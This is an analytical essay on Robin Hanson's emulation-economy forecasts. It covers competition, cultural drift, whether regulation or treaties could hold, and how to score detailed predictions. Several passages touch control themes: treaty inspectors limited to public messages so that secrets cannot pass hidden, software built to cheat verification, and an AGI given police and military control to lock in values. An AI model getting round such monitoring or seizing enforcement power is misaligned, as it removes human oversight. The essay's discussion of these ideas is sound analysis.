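Hanson also uses competition to predict emulations' institutions. He expects emulations to make more use of prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, and to use combinatorial auctions, where bidders can name a price for a whole package of items. In his review on Slate Star Codex, Alexander calls it "a dangerous assumption" that a more competitive future will converge on the best institutions. He compares it to a forecast from 1900 that English would drop the letters C, X and Q because they were inefficient. He notes that Hanson has been promoting prediction markets for decades, with varying success.

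Competition between individual writers doesn't produce spelling reform, because the reform helps only if almost everyone joins in. A writer who gives up the letter C on his own only confuses his readers. Laws and technical standards have the same problem. Hiring doesn't, because an employer who finds a better plumber can hire her without asking anyone else.

A firm can set up a prediction market by itself, so this doesn't explain why so few have. Perhaps the markets are less useful than Hanson believes. Or perhaps they would help the firm, but its managers don't want a public price on whether their project will be late. In that case, competition has not yet been strong enough to overcome the managers' resistance.

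Even ordinary good practice spreads slowly. *What Drives Differences in Management?* (Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 32,000 American factories and found very large differences in how systematically they were run, which account for about a fifth of the spread in productivity. Competition was one of four factors linked to these differences, so it does seem to have some effect. But 40% of the variation was between factories belonging to the same firm, so a company can apparently use a better method in one factory and not in another.

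Copying could solve this for small groups, because a copied team would keep its working habits. Good habits could then spread the same way good minds do. A city's courts or a profession's standards can't spread this way, because they depend on people who are already there and are used to something else.

Hanson's reply on Overcoming Bias doesn't address this objection. He describes Alexander as accepting nearly all his claims about what would happen in an emulation economy, and as disagreeing mainly about how likely and how valuable that economy is. But institutions affect which minds prosper. A firm that promotes whoever wins bets on its prediction market would reward good judgement more, and charm less, than a firm whose managers promote the people they like. So if Hanson is wrong about the institutions, he may also be wrong about which minds would prosper.

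### What the baseline defence concedes

Hanson argues that competition can be a useful reference point even if it is unusual. His Overcoming Bias post *Rah Simple Scenarios* gives the example of someone thinking about the next century. Even if a major war is likely, it may be best to start by imagining a century without one, because this makes it easier to work out what a war between India and Pakistan would change. He says economists often start from supply and demand for this reason, more than because they think markets usually work that way. He admits that the actual future probably won't match his simple scenario, but thinks that starting with it helps you plan how to explore the alternatives.

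This is a sensible way to use a model, but it means accepting that choosing a baseline is no evidence that the baseline is likely. Hanson sometimes makes the stronger claim. On The Not Unreasonable Podcast, he called competition "one of the most robust things we can use to predict outcomes" in strange worlds. The baseline defence can't support that claim, which has to be tested against the evidence about fertility and factories.

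The defence also works better for wages than for minds. If a government taxes every emulation $1 an hour, the lowest wage that covers its costs rises from $2 to $3. An economist can work this out from the baseline without knowing anything about the emulations. Now suppose that selection stops after 24 monthly rounds. A trait that gives a 5% advantage will end up in about 26% of emulations if it starts in 10% of them, but in about 3% if it starts in 1%. To predict how common the trait will be, we need to know how common it was at the beginning, which we can ignore in the equilibrium model.

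The starting population would be unusual. Hanson expects the first, destructive scans to be of people at the peak of their careers, and scans of younger people to come later. If selection were incomplete, the traits of the typical emulation would depend heavily on who was willing to have their brain destroyed in the first few years. Perhaps these would be terminally ill professionals, or enthusiasts for the technology. We can't learn much about either group from studies of who performs well at work.

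### Cultural drift

Hanson's more recent writing focuses on the problem of weak selection. He argues that human cultures are drifting away from habits that would help them survive. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a reader's summary of his 2024 talk at the forecasting conference Manifest, begins by comparing cultures to species. Evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and Hanson thinks the same is true of cultures. He also thinks selection between cultures has become much weaker, because there are fewer cultures and less famine and war to destroy the ones that do badly.

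*Our Big Oops* compares a culture to a car, which stays on the road only if the driver can correct its course faster than the road bends. Three hundred years ago, hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures changed slowly, and neighbours soon replaced any that went badly wrong. Now the world's elites share one culture, activists change its norms quickly, and cultures rarely die. Hanson thinks differences in fertility are the main selection pressure left, and these take centuries to work. He worries about norms that people enforce on each other, but not about technology and business practices, which one person or firm can change alone and which are improving at record rates.

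Shortly before the fifteenth anniversary of his "Dream Time" essay, Robin Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that he had noticed the fall in variety and selection but missed that cultures were also changing faster from within. He added that he hadn't thought much about how hard and painful it might be to bring strong selection back.

He also applies the theory to emulations in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, on Overcoming Bias. He expects selection to become much stronger, because digital minds' wages would quickly fall to subsistence if regulation allowed it. He is unsure whether variety would increase. Cheap communication and crowded cities would pull everyone towards a single culture, but different groups might handle the transition from human workers differently. He sees no reason to expect less drift from within.

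This leaves his economic argument mostly intact. An employer can choose a more able or harder-working mind without changing anyone else's norms, so these traits resemble the business practices that he thinks still evolve well. But the theory makes it harder to believe that emulations would return to the values of poor farmers. Honour, hierarchy and religion depend largely on communities to enforce them, so by Hanson's account they evolve when whole cultures compete and some of them die. In his book, most emulations live in a few big cities, and most wages go to 1,000 lineages that know each other very well. That looks more like today's single elite culture than like hundreds of thousands of separate villages, so there could be very little competition between cultures even if emulations competed intensely for jobs.

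Firms provide a partial counterexample. In another Overcoming Bias post, Hanson says that cultural decay is now the main way firms lose value. Competition doesn't stop their cultures from decaying, but it does allow newer firms to replace them. Emulation firms could fail and be replaced within days, which might keep workplace norms useful. Such rapid replacement would do less to keep norms about family, faith or politics useful, unless those norms also affected profits.

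In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson is hopeful that capitalism could drive the cultures of AIs or emulations strongly enough to end cultural drift. He thinks this would fail if people loved the new minds enough to protect them from markets, or feared them enough to force them to keep human values. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he sees a real prospect of humans imposing strong controls, at least for a while, whereas his book had assumed that attempts to prevent unwelcome outcomes would mostly fail.

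## Whether regulation or coordination would intervene

In a passage quoted on Bet On It, Hanson assumes that social systems will "mostly fail to prevent" unwelcome outcomes and gives three examples: robots dominating the world, ordinary humans ending up on the sidelines, and humans losing the ability to earn wages. All three concern biological humans. To forecast emulations' minds, he also has to assume that nobody limits copying, sets emulations' pay or restricts what owners may do to a mind. The first assumption could hold without the second, since a government might let human wages collapse but still forbid anyone to run a million copies of one worker.

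Hanson knows that readers dislike the assumption. In his blog post *Problem, No Solution Taboo?*, he suggests that people hear it as disloyal to the political system and hostile to those who would lose out. That may explain some of the angrier reactions to the book, but it isn't evidence that politics would fail. His reasons for expecting politics to fail are that people could evade the laws and that places without such laws would undercut places with them.

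### What the laws would change

In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), Hanson and the bioethicist James Hughes argued by email about what governments could do. Hughes had called the scenario in Hanson's 1994 essay a "dismal, elitist utopia". He wanted controls on how many copies uploads could make, a 50-hour limit on the working week, and a ban on drugs or chips that make workers loyal. He also wanted uploads to spend at least 30% of their computing time on themselves.

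Hanson replied that the only way to raise uploads' pay far above the cost of making them would be to prevent most uploads from existing. Avoiding Darwinian selection would also require strictly limiting the number of copies of each person. These two policies would affect his forecast differently.

| Law | Effect on pay and leisure | Effect on which minds are common |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the total number of emulations | Pay stays above running costs | The most productive still fill the permitted places |
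| Cap on copies of each person | Pay still falls if enough people agree to a scan | Many more lineages, with less extreme ability |
| Minimum wage | Emulations with jobs can afford leisure | Less productive minds find no work |
| Ban on mind tweaks | Little change | Workers stay closer to the humans Hanson describes |

Suppose the economy needs a billion emulations and the law caps copies at 1,000 per person, so employers need a million originals. If employers could pick the most productive million of the eight billion living people, those originals would average about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean in productivity, compared with 4.95 for the top one in a million. With a correlation of 0.2 between productivity and conscientiousness, average conscientiousness would fall only from 1.0 to 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. Even a cap of ten copies would leave it at about 0.5. A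 cap would therefore weaken the trait forecast without reversing it, but it would rule out Hanson's prediction that most emulations descend from a thousand people or fewer.

A minimum wage could make selection harsher. In the earlier example, workers from one lineage answered 105 customer queries an hour and workers from the other answered 100. If the law sets pay at $8 an hour, competition pushes the price of an answer down to about 7.6 cents, where a faster worker brings in just enough to cover the wage. A slower worker brings in only $7.62 an hour, so nobody hires the slower workers. Without the law, they could have kept their jobs for a while by accepting slightly lower pay, because they cost only $2 an hour to run.

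A ban on tweaking minds would make Hanson's forecast more likely to hold. Alexander's drugged and rewired workers could exist only if owners were free to alter minds, and without alterations the typical worker is more likely to remain recognisably human. However, owners could still copy people who were unusually loyal to begin with.

### Hidden copies

To show how an upload might evade a wage law, Hanson imagines one called John Smith, whose new business needs 10,000 workers. The hardware for each worker costs $1 a year, but the legal wage is $100 a year. Hiring them legally would cost $1 million a year, while secretly running 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000 plus the expense of hiding the computers. His copies presumably won't complain, so inspectors can't rely on workers to report him. Hanson thought the authorities might have to inspect every computer that could run uploads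 efficiently, or work out how many people each product must have taken to make.

The incentive to cheat grows with the gap between the legal wage and the market wage. If the legal wage were $2 a year, John would save at most $10,000 by cheating, rather than $990,000. Hanson found it hard to imagine regulation raising uploads' pay to more than ten times its unregulated level. If unregulated pay were $1 a year, the regulated wage would then be at most $10, so he concluded that uploads' wages would be very low by today's standards whatever the law.

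The factor of ten is a guess. Even if it is right, Hanson concedes more than he seems to notice, because an emulation's way of life depends on its pay relative to its own running costs, not human wages today. If 12 hours of work a day just cover the hardware at the unregulated wage, 72 minutes cover it at ten times that wage. Those emulations would be rich by their own standards, so Hanson's argument that poverty would bring back the values of farmers wouldn't apply. Work-centred minds might still spread if the law let them spend their extra earnings on copying themselves, but a cap on copying would prevent that.

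Hughes answered that employers already evade minimum wage laws, and that the solution is to enforce the laws better. He admitted that he broke the speed limit every day on his way to work but had received only two tickets in ten years. Catching every speeder with police officers would cost too much, but trackers in cars could do it cheaply. He expected technology to make other kinds of surveillance cheaper too, and wanted voters to decide how much privacy to give up for it.

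John's fraud would be easier to hide with 10,000 copies than with a billion, because large computing centres need a lot of power and cooling, which an inspector could look for. Hanson's forecast is about the typical emulation, so a law could make it wrong even if many small businesses broke that law.

Some of the proposed policies depend on each other. A basic income, which Hughes supported, would need a limit on copying if it covered uploads. Bostrom points out that guaranteeing a minimum income to uploads who can reproduce freely would quickly bankrupt the programme. If their number doubled every week, the bill would be about a thousand times as large after ten weeks.

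Voting raises a similar difficulty, because if every copy had an equal vote, the lineages that copied themselves most would have the most say over limits on copying. A government that wanted such limits to last would probably have to pass them before there were many emulations, or restrict emulations' votes. Hughes wondered whether a future legislature might need one chamber for personalities and another for bodies.

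### Countries that regulate and countries that don't

A country that could enforce its laws at home would still have to compete with countries that had no such laws. Hanson said that regulators would have to prevent "free wage zones" and that this would require global governance, and Hughes agreed.

Shulman argues that if economies double every few weeks, a country whose looser rules allow a more productive kind of emulation could soon have most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries might then drop their rules to keep up. If they didn't, the leading country could spread its values as it grew, or disarm the others. Bostrom adds that governments might relax their rules because they expect to fall behind, even before they do.

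Suppose two economies start at the same size. One doubles every month, and the other, held back by regulation, doubles every two months. After *t* months,

size of the first ÷ size of the second = 2^*t* ÷ 2^(*t*/2) = 2^(*t*/2)

After a year, the first economy has grown 4,096-fold and the second 64-fold, so the first is 64 times as large. The table shows how much this ratio depends on the cost of regulation.

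| Doubling time of the regulated economy | Gap after one year | Gap after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 months | 2-fold | 4.5-fold |
| 1.5 months | 16-fold | 256-fold |
| 2 months | 64-fold | 4,096-fold |

Hanson expects the emulation era to last only a year or two, so a country could probably survive the era with rules that lengthened its doubling time by 10%. A ban on loyalty drugs might lengthen it by no more than that. A tight cap on the total number of emulations would lengthen it far more, because adding workers drives the growth.

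The estimate of a 64-fold gap also assumes that the slower country doesn't respond to the faster one with sanctions, trade restrictions, force or an agreement. But the faster country might depend heavily on others. If it used 10 gigawatts of power at the start and its energy use grew in step with its output, after a year it would need about 41 terawatts, roughly twice what the world uses now. It would have to buy fuel, materials and land abroad long before then, and other countries could refuse to sell.

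Those countries might also have plenty of time to respond, because together they would start much larger. If the unregulated country began with 1% of their combined output, it would take a little over 13 months to catch up at the speeds in the example. A smaller economy can also have influence out of proportion to its size. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (Assadi, 2023) points out that North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery it could fire at Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of the influence.

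The most successful country isn't always the least regulated. By Assadi's figures, Britain went from about 1% of world output to about 15% through industrialisation. In 1847, when Britain was the leading industrial power, Parliament limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours' work a day, and Britain remained ahead for decades afterwards. An economic leader can therefore adopt some labour laws without losing its lead, although no competitor at the time could double its economy in a month.

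### Bottlenecks

Caplan thinks zoning and scarce resources would keep any country from growing that fast. He expects Hanson to reply that the emulation economy would start wherever the rules were friendliest, but argues that even the friendliest governments have plenty of regulations, especially for technologies that threaten people in power. He adds that if emulations were bad at even one crucial task, humans would have to do it at human speed.

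Caplan quotes one of Hanson's arguments for fast growth, which starts from a 3D printer that can print about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half could be made equally fast, the printer could copy itself in a week, or in about five weeks if those parts took ten times as long. Hanson infers that today's manufacturing technology could reproduce itself in weeks to months.

But a printer also needs a building, electricity and permission to operate. If each new factory needs a permit that takes six months, and the owner can apply only once the previous factory is running, the number of factories doubles every six months however fast the printers are. If the owner can get many permits in advance, the delay matters much less. So it matters whether an emulation economy could do most of the slow steps ahead of time or in parallel, which Hanson's printer calculation doesn't address.

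Hanson also argues from history. In his summary of the debate on Overcoming Bias, he notes that growth rates have twice jumped by more than a factor of fifty. He adds that Caplan seems to accept that standard growth models predict much faster growth once factories can make substitutes for workers. Caplan considers two historical jumps very weak evidence for such an extraordinary claim, and says he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's annual growth rate.

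If Caplan is right, regulated countries have much less to fear. Suppose an unregulated country grows at 6% a year and a regulated one at 3%. A 64-fold gap between them would take about 145 years to develop, which leaves a lot of time for diplomacy. The argument that restraint would fail therefore depends almost as much on the growth forecast as on politics.

### Agreements between countries

Bostrom argues that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control the evolution of future minds. A singleton might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or a moral code that people everywhere enforced. He reasons that any smaller power that gave up some productivity to protect play or love would eventually lose ground to rivals that didn't.

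Bostrom doesn't think a singleton could simply prevent hard-driving minds from appearing. Some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure, and others might change in that direction through learning or enhancement. Changing the economic incentives would be more practical. If an emulation that does nothing but work earns $2.10 an hour and one that also enjoys music earns $2.00, a tax of ten cents an hour on the first removes its advantage. The singleton could still leave some jobs to the more efficient type. Bostrom also warns that a singleton could make oppression global and permanent.

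Shulman suggests a way for rival governments to police a treaty without trusting each other. Each government supplies inspectors copied from a mind whose loyalties it has tested. The inspectors work in joint teams inside a program whose code everyone can read, and each can raise the alarm independently. They may send only short, public messages, so that they can't pass on secrets in hidden form. The governments regularly restore the inspectors to their saved states, which erases what they have learned about the countries they inspect.

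Such inspectors could find John Smith's hidden copies. Shulman imagines as many as one inspector per resident. If inspectors and residents each cost $2 an hour to run, this would double the cost of running the population, whereas one inspector per hundred residents would add only two cents an hour per resident. But if Hanson is right that keeping many copies' values the same is expensive, the cost would be higher.

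Code that everyone can read can still be unsafe. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers had to write software that appeared to verify nuclear disarmament honestly but secretly cheated. The winning program changed how much data it analysed, so an object with very little fissile material could pass as a nuclear weapon. With such a program, a country could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Emulated experts could check code far more thoroughly than today's inspectors, but other emulated experts would be trying to fool them.

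Coordination might also come too late. Shulman thinks emulations would probably want to form a singleton if they could, to escape the pressure to run ever riskier experiments on their own minds. But by then, selection might already have given them quite inhuman values. He therefore recommends choosing and testing the first emulations carefully, so that any later agreement reflects values closer to human ones.

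### A ban that held and one that didn't

Assadi mentions the international campaign against CFCs, ozone-damaging chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Countries agreed to restrict them in the 1987 Montreal Protocol. Every UN member has ratified the treaty, and together they have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. Members also restricted trade in these substances with countries that stayed out, and rich members helped poorer ones pay for alternatives.

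Some producers violated the ban on CFC-11, and air samples revealed this even though nobody had inspected the factories. *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) reported that emissions of the chemical had risen by about a quarter after 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. By 2019, global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level.

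The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979, anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

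Limits on emulations would be harder to maintain than limits on CFCs, because copying workers would be far more profitable than using a slightly cheaper refrigerant. A small group of hidden emulations might be as hard to find as a bioweapons laboratory. But changing what the typical emulation is like would require running an enormous number of copies, and the computers running them would be much easier to detect.

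Assadi also notes that very different countries have adopted similar rules on human cloning, which in a sense copies people too. But no country has given up much by forbidding it, because a cloned child would take as long to raise and educate as any other.

### Competition or deliberate choice

Assadi generalises the problem beyond emulations. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming could feed more people on the same land, so over thousands of years farmers displaced most hunter-gatherers. No Stone Age community could have arranged a worldwide agreement to stop this.

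He thinks humanity could avoid such a future through a world government, strong coordination between independent states, or a lasting advantage of defence over attack. With a strong enough defence, a society could keep an uncompetitive way of life because its neighbours couldn't impose theirs, much as the sea protected some hunter-gatherers on remote islands from farmers. Without any of these conditions, he finds it difficult to see how anyone could stop the competition. This gives a lower bound:

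P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

If someone puts each of these at 50%, for example, the bound is 12.5%. Assadi doesn't propose his own numbers, but wants to show that dismissing the possibility requires being very confident about at least one of the three conditions. The formula leaves out extinction and a seizure of power by AI, which would reduce the overall probability. It also covers humanity's whole future, so it doesn't estimate how likely governments are to restrain competition in the year or two of Hanson's era.

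Other writers have studied how someone might deliberately lock in society's values. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by William MacAskill, summarizes an argument from *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, that a dominant power could build an AGI whose goal is to enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and army, and store copies of it in several places. As later versions learned and changed, the original could check that they still had the same goal. Two countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way, provided that each could verify the other's systems.

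This resembles Shulman's inspectors, except that the enforcers don't have to be copies of people. If such systems existed before emulations, governments could enforce limits on copying from the start, without waiting for groups of loyal emulations to evolve. But Hanson's scenario rules this out by assuming that emulations arrive well before other AI reaches human ability. A forecaster who drops this assumption would consider effective regulation more likely.

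MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen. He expects this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty (measured as variance) over how good the long-run future will be, mostly through events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. New technology could also let rulers choose the next generation's preferences. They then wouldn't need to suppress dissent, because nobody would want to rebel.

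In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of an earlier book by MacAskill, Hanson objects that MacAskill mixes up two ways for values to stop changing. An immortal power with stable values might take over the world and prevent any deviation, or competition in a stable universe might make the fittest values the most common without anyone being in charge. Hanson's economics applies to competition, but to predict values after a takeover he would have to know who took over and what they wanted. Even competition needs stable conditions to fix values, and an economy that doubles every month for a year or two and then gives way to something else would be very unstable.

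## Whether the predictions are too specific

Even if competition continued without government interference, Hanson could be wrong because he predicts so much. He says in *My Questions For Bryan*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that the book makes hundreds of specific forecasts. Alexander's review on Slate Star Codex mentions two pages on the swear words people might use in the far future. Alexander accepts that Hanson isn't explicitly overconfident, but finds it weird that anyone would try to predict so much detail.

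### Why more detail means lower odds

Suppose there is a 90% chance that emulations swear, a 60% chance that, if they do, they swear more than we do, and a 10% chance that someone today could guess their favourite word. Each added detail makes the forecast more vivid but less likely to be right, and the chance of getting all three right is about 5%.

People often judge a prediction to be more probable when it includes more detail, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations.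 The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. They can't both be right, because two events together can't be more probable than one of them alone.

A detail misleads people more when it supplies a cause. In another experiment, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When "over 55" described a second man instead, only 29% made the mistake. Hanson gives a reason for nearly every prediction, so the book may feel more convincing than it should.

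Some of the effect may not be a mistake. A forecaster who had never thought about Poland might learn from the question that there was a plausible route to a crisis. And as a discussion on Overcoming Bias points out, you can know that added detail can inflate an estimate without knowing how far to lower yours, or whether your estimate without the detail was too low.

*Burdensome Details*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recommends asking where each detail in a futurist's story came from. Hanson's prediction that emulations will swear does fairly well on this test. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Andy Fitch, he said he assumes that practices we don't fully understand will continue, so if we swear, emulations will too. He also compares emulations to high-stress workers today, who swear, insult and tease each other. Both reasons support his prediction, but neither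 would help anyone guess which swear words emulations will use.

### One scenario or several

Sandberg explains in his review that futurists usually write several scenarios to cover a range of possibilities. They include details to draw readers in, and don't expect anyone to believe any single scenario. Hanson uses a single baseline scenario, and thinks many professional futurists treat this approach as taboo. Baum (2017), in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, replies that the futurists he knows are open to a wide range of approaches.

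Writing several scenarios doesn't necessarily make people more cautious. In three field experiments, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015, *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*) found that using multiple scenarios neither raised nor lowered experts' confidence overall. The experts changed their view of an investment according to how it fared in a given scenario. Someone who planned only around Hanson's scenario would presumably change their mind only in the directions it supports.

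Hanson's way of choosing details creates a less obvious problem. In a passage Sandberg quotes, Hanson says he picks the most likely option when one clearly stands out. But a scenario made entirely of the most likely options can be very unusual. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and you toss it 40 times, the most likely sequence is 40 heads, although a typical run has about 24.

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a related criticism of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress whose writers imagined the most plausible next step each time. People who plan building work this way tend to finish late. Hanson describes an equilibrium instead of a timetable, so delays don't add up in the same way, but his scenario could still be less typical of similar futures than he hopes.

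When no option stands out, Hanson tends to pick one that is simple to analyse. This is reasonable in a baseline, but a detail chosen for simplicity isn't really a prediction, so it would be unfair to count it as a failure if it turned out wrong.

### Whether the details depend on each other

Hanson told Fitch that he worries about persuading people unfairly, because details can make a scenario easier to imagine without providing evidence for it. He defends the details by saying that he almost never combines several of them to reach another conclusion ("I'm not essentially relying on their conjunction"). Readers can therefore reject some of them, or assume the opposite, and most of the book still works.

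This is a good answer for predictions that follow directly from the basic assumptions. Even if Hanson is wrong about swearing, he can still be right about how far apart two fast emulations can be while holding a conversation.

It works less well for the forecast of emulations' values, which has several steps. Wages have to fall, poverty has to push people back towards farmers' values, and this has to happen before the era ends. If these steps have probabilities of 80%, 50% and 50%, each given the earlier ones, there is only a 20% chance that emulations become more religious for this reason. Hanson told Fitch that his account of why values have changed is "certainly questionable (but plausible-enough)". The prediction about swearing depends on fewer steps than the one about honour and hierarchy, though it sounds sillier.

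### What Hanson's odds mean

Hanson puts the chance that his exact scenario will happen at much less than one in a thousand. He expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% without assuming that they do.

We can learn almost nothing from the first figure about how reliable the details are. If a book makes 300 independent predictions and each has a 97.7% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is slightly below one in a thousand, but on average about 293 of them would be right.

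The other two figures depend on how likely the assumptions are. If the analysis were useful only when they hold, a 30% chance of being useful in that case and a 10% chance overall would imply a one-in-three chance that they hold. For someone who gave the assumptions a 5% chance, those cases would contribute only 1.5 percentage points. To reach 10% overall, the analysis would also have to be useful in about 9% of cases where the assumptions fail. This is possible, since some of the economics applies to any software that can replace workers, but the psychology mostly doesn't.

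It is also unclear what "usefully informed" means. If Hanson's 30% refers to possible futures, we will see only one possible future, and he allows up to a 70% chance that the book won't help with it even if his assumptions hold. So if it didn't help, that would barely count against him.

If he means 30% of the questions that come up in one future, someone could in principle test this by asking people who had read the book and people who hadn't to estimate the same probabilities, then comparing their Brier scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

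For example, suppose readers think there is a 60% chance that most emulations live in a handful of cities, and non-readers think the chance is 20%. If they do, readers score 0.16 and non-readers 0.64. If they don't, readers score 0.36 and non-readers 0.04.

A book that moved its readers' estimates up or down at random would improve about half of them. If "usefully informed" only meant that readers did better than non-readers on a question, 30% would be worse than chance. So Hanson must mean something more demanding, perhaps that the analysis helps enough to improve a decision. The passage gives no threshold, so we can't tell whether 30% is modest or ambitious. Comparing the average scores of readers and non-readers would be easier, and would also measure how much the book helps or harms.

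### Five random pages

Hanson also proposed a test that doesn't require waiting for emulations. In *My Questions For Bryan*, he asked critics to accept his premises and judge how well each forecast agrees with simple, widely accepted academic theory. He then asked Caplan how Hanson would rank against tenured social scientists who had attempted the same task. In another Econlib post (2016), Caplan answered that Hanson would be at the 20th percentile for accuracy and at least the 99th for number of forecasts. He added that if employers copied the most robot-like people and treated them as slaves, at least 90% of Hanson's details would be wrong.

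Hanson thought most of the details hardly depended on how docile emulations were, so he challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan used a random number generator but drew only from the parts on economics, organization and sociology, three of the book's six. He got pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336, which cover innovation, the size of cities, mass labour markets, personal identity and the fate of biological humans.

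In the resulting post on Bet On It, Caplan commented on the pages passage by passage. He agreed, for example, that copying whole teams would help productive firms displace others, but disagreed that emulations would live in much larger cities, noting that telecommuting has had little effect on cities so far. At the end he was "more inclined to say Robin's only 80% wrong", though he said he wasn't sure how to score the exercise and asked readers for suggestions.

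In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted 23 quoted passages and set four aside. Caplan had said he couldn't judge one, another was a dispute about the word "participate", and Hanson thought Caplan had misread the other two. Caplan disagreed with 12 of the remaining 19, or 63%. Six of these disagreements came from his view that emulations would be robot-like, and Hanson said that without that view Caplan would have found only six of the 19 wrong.

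The result depends heavily on what one counts:

| Way of counting | Wrong | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's recount | 12 | 19 | 63% |
| Also counting the three objections that Hanson set aside | 15 | 22 | 68% |
| Counting those three, but not the passages Caplan called "very vague, but ok" | 15 | 19 | 79% |
| Hanson's recount, with the six robot-like objections changed to agreement | 6 | 19 | 32% |
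| Hanson's recount, with those six passages removed | 6 | 13 | 46% |

Caplan's 80% and Hanson's 63% are compatible. Much of the difference comes from three vague passages that Caplan accepted. One of them says that larger cities could allow great increases in social complexity, a claim that would be hard to get wrong. In his recount, Hanson gives himself full credit for these passages, even though readers learn very little from them.

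The fourth row is probably too generous to Hanson. It assumes Caplan would have accepted all six passages if he had expected emulations to be more humanlike, but he might have found other problems with them. He also agreed with one passage, about emulations leaving humans' property alone, largely because he expects emulations to be robot-like.

The sample is also small. Of the passages Hanson kept, Caplan disagreed with one in three on page 336 and four in five on page 304. Passages on the same page often concern the same subject, so the audit has closer to five independent observations than 19.

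A bigger weakness is that the only grader was Caplan, who rejected the book's central premise and had already said that if he was right to do so, at least 90% of its details would be wrong. Alexander also admires Hanson but, by Hanson's account, accepted nearly all the book's main claims, so his verdict differs from Caplan's mostly because they make different assumptions about emulations.

Caplan also judged the forecasts by how plausible he found them, since there are no outcomes to check. Hanson had asked critics to judge them against the academic consensus, and he complained that Caplan cited no research. Even perfect agreement with that consensus would show only that Hanson had applied current theories correctly, and those theories could be wrong about emulations.

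Two readers separately questioned Hanson's support for the economic benefits of em cities, which gives the objection more weight. Baum noticed that on page 215 Hanson supports his claim about these benefits with a press article about Amazon's large data centres. Baum thinks the claim may be true but doesn't follow from the article. According to a comment on Overcoming Bias, an economist's customer review also criticised Hanson for not showing what emulations would gain from living close together.

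Hanson can reply that fast emulations would notice communication delays across a city, that perhaps a fifth of them would do physical work, and that all of them would need hardware that somebody maintains. This makes some clustering likely, but we can't conclude from it that most emulations would live in a handful of cities.

### Forty details that share a premise

Caplan's disagreements came in groups. Besides the six about robot-like emulations, two more came from his view that humans would own all the emulations and all the wealth. So eight of the 12 depend on the same picture of emulations as obedient property. If Caplan is right about that picture, Hanson gets many things wrong at once, and if Hanson is right, most of the eight objections disappear. (Which of them is right depends on the evidence about docile workers.)

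A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose a book makes 40 predictions that depend on one premise, which has a 50% chance of being true. If the premise holds, each prediction has a 90% chance of being right. If it fails, each has a 30% chance. The expected accuracy is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

or 24 correct predictions out of 40. The chance that all 40 are right is

0.5 × 0.9^40 + 0.5 × 0.3^40 ≈ 0.0074

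which is less than 1%. So the exact scenario is very unlikely even though most of its details will come true on average.

But 60% is also misleading, because the book will almost certainly do much better or much worse than that. If the premise holds, the book gets about 36 predictions right, and if it fails, about 12. The chance of getting between 20 and 30 right is less than 1%.

If the 40 predictions were independent and each had a 60% chance of being right, the average number right would also be 24, but the actual number would usually be close to 24. The chance of getting all 40 right would be about one in 750 million. A shared premise therefore makes both complete success and widespread failure much more likely.

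It also means that checking a few predictions would reveal a lot about the rest. If the first five were all right, the probability of the premise would rise from 50% to more than 99%. If three were right and two wrong, it would fall to about 36%.

The real book has more than one important premise. Suppose 20 of the predictions depend on one premise and the other 20 on another, and the premises are independent, with the same odds. Then there is a 25% chance of getting about 36 right, a 25% chance of about 12, and a 50% chance of about 24. In the last case, the average would hide that one half of the book was mostly right and the other mostly wrong.

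This seems closer to Hanson's situation. He lists several predictions that he thinks don't depend on how robot-like emulations are, including low wages, career length, delays in virtual meetings and copies that work for a few hours. The predictions about identity and social life on page 304 depend on it much more. The book could therefore be a good guide to emulations' working conditions but a poor one to their character.

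### The case for detail

Hanson is so specific mainly because he believes people think about the future abstractly. He told Fitch that this makes them more gullible and more prone to wishful thinking, whereas when they think concretely, they pay more attention to practical limits and expect their theories to have exceptions. In the book, he says one sign of success will be that his scenario sounds more like a history text or business casebook than a comic book.

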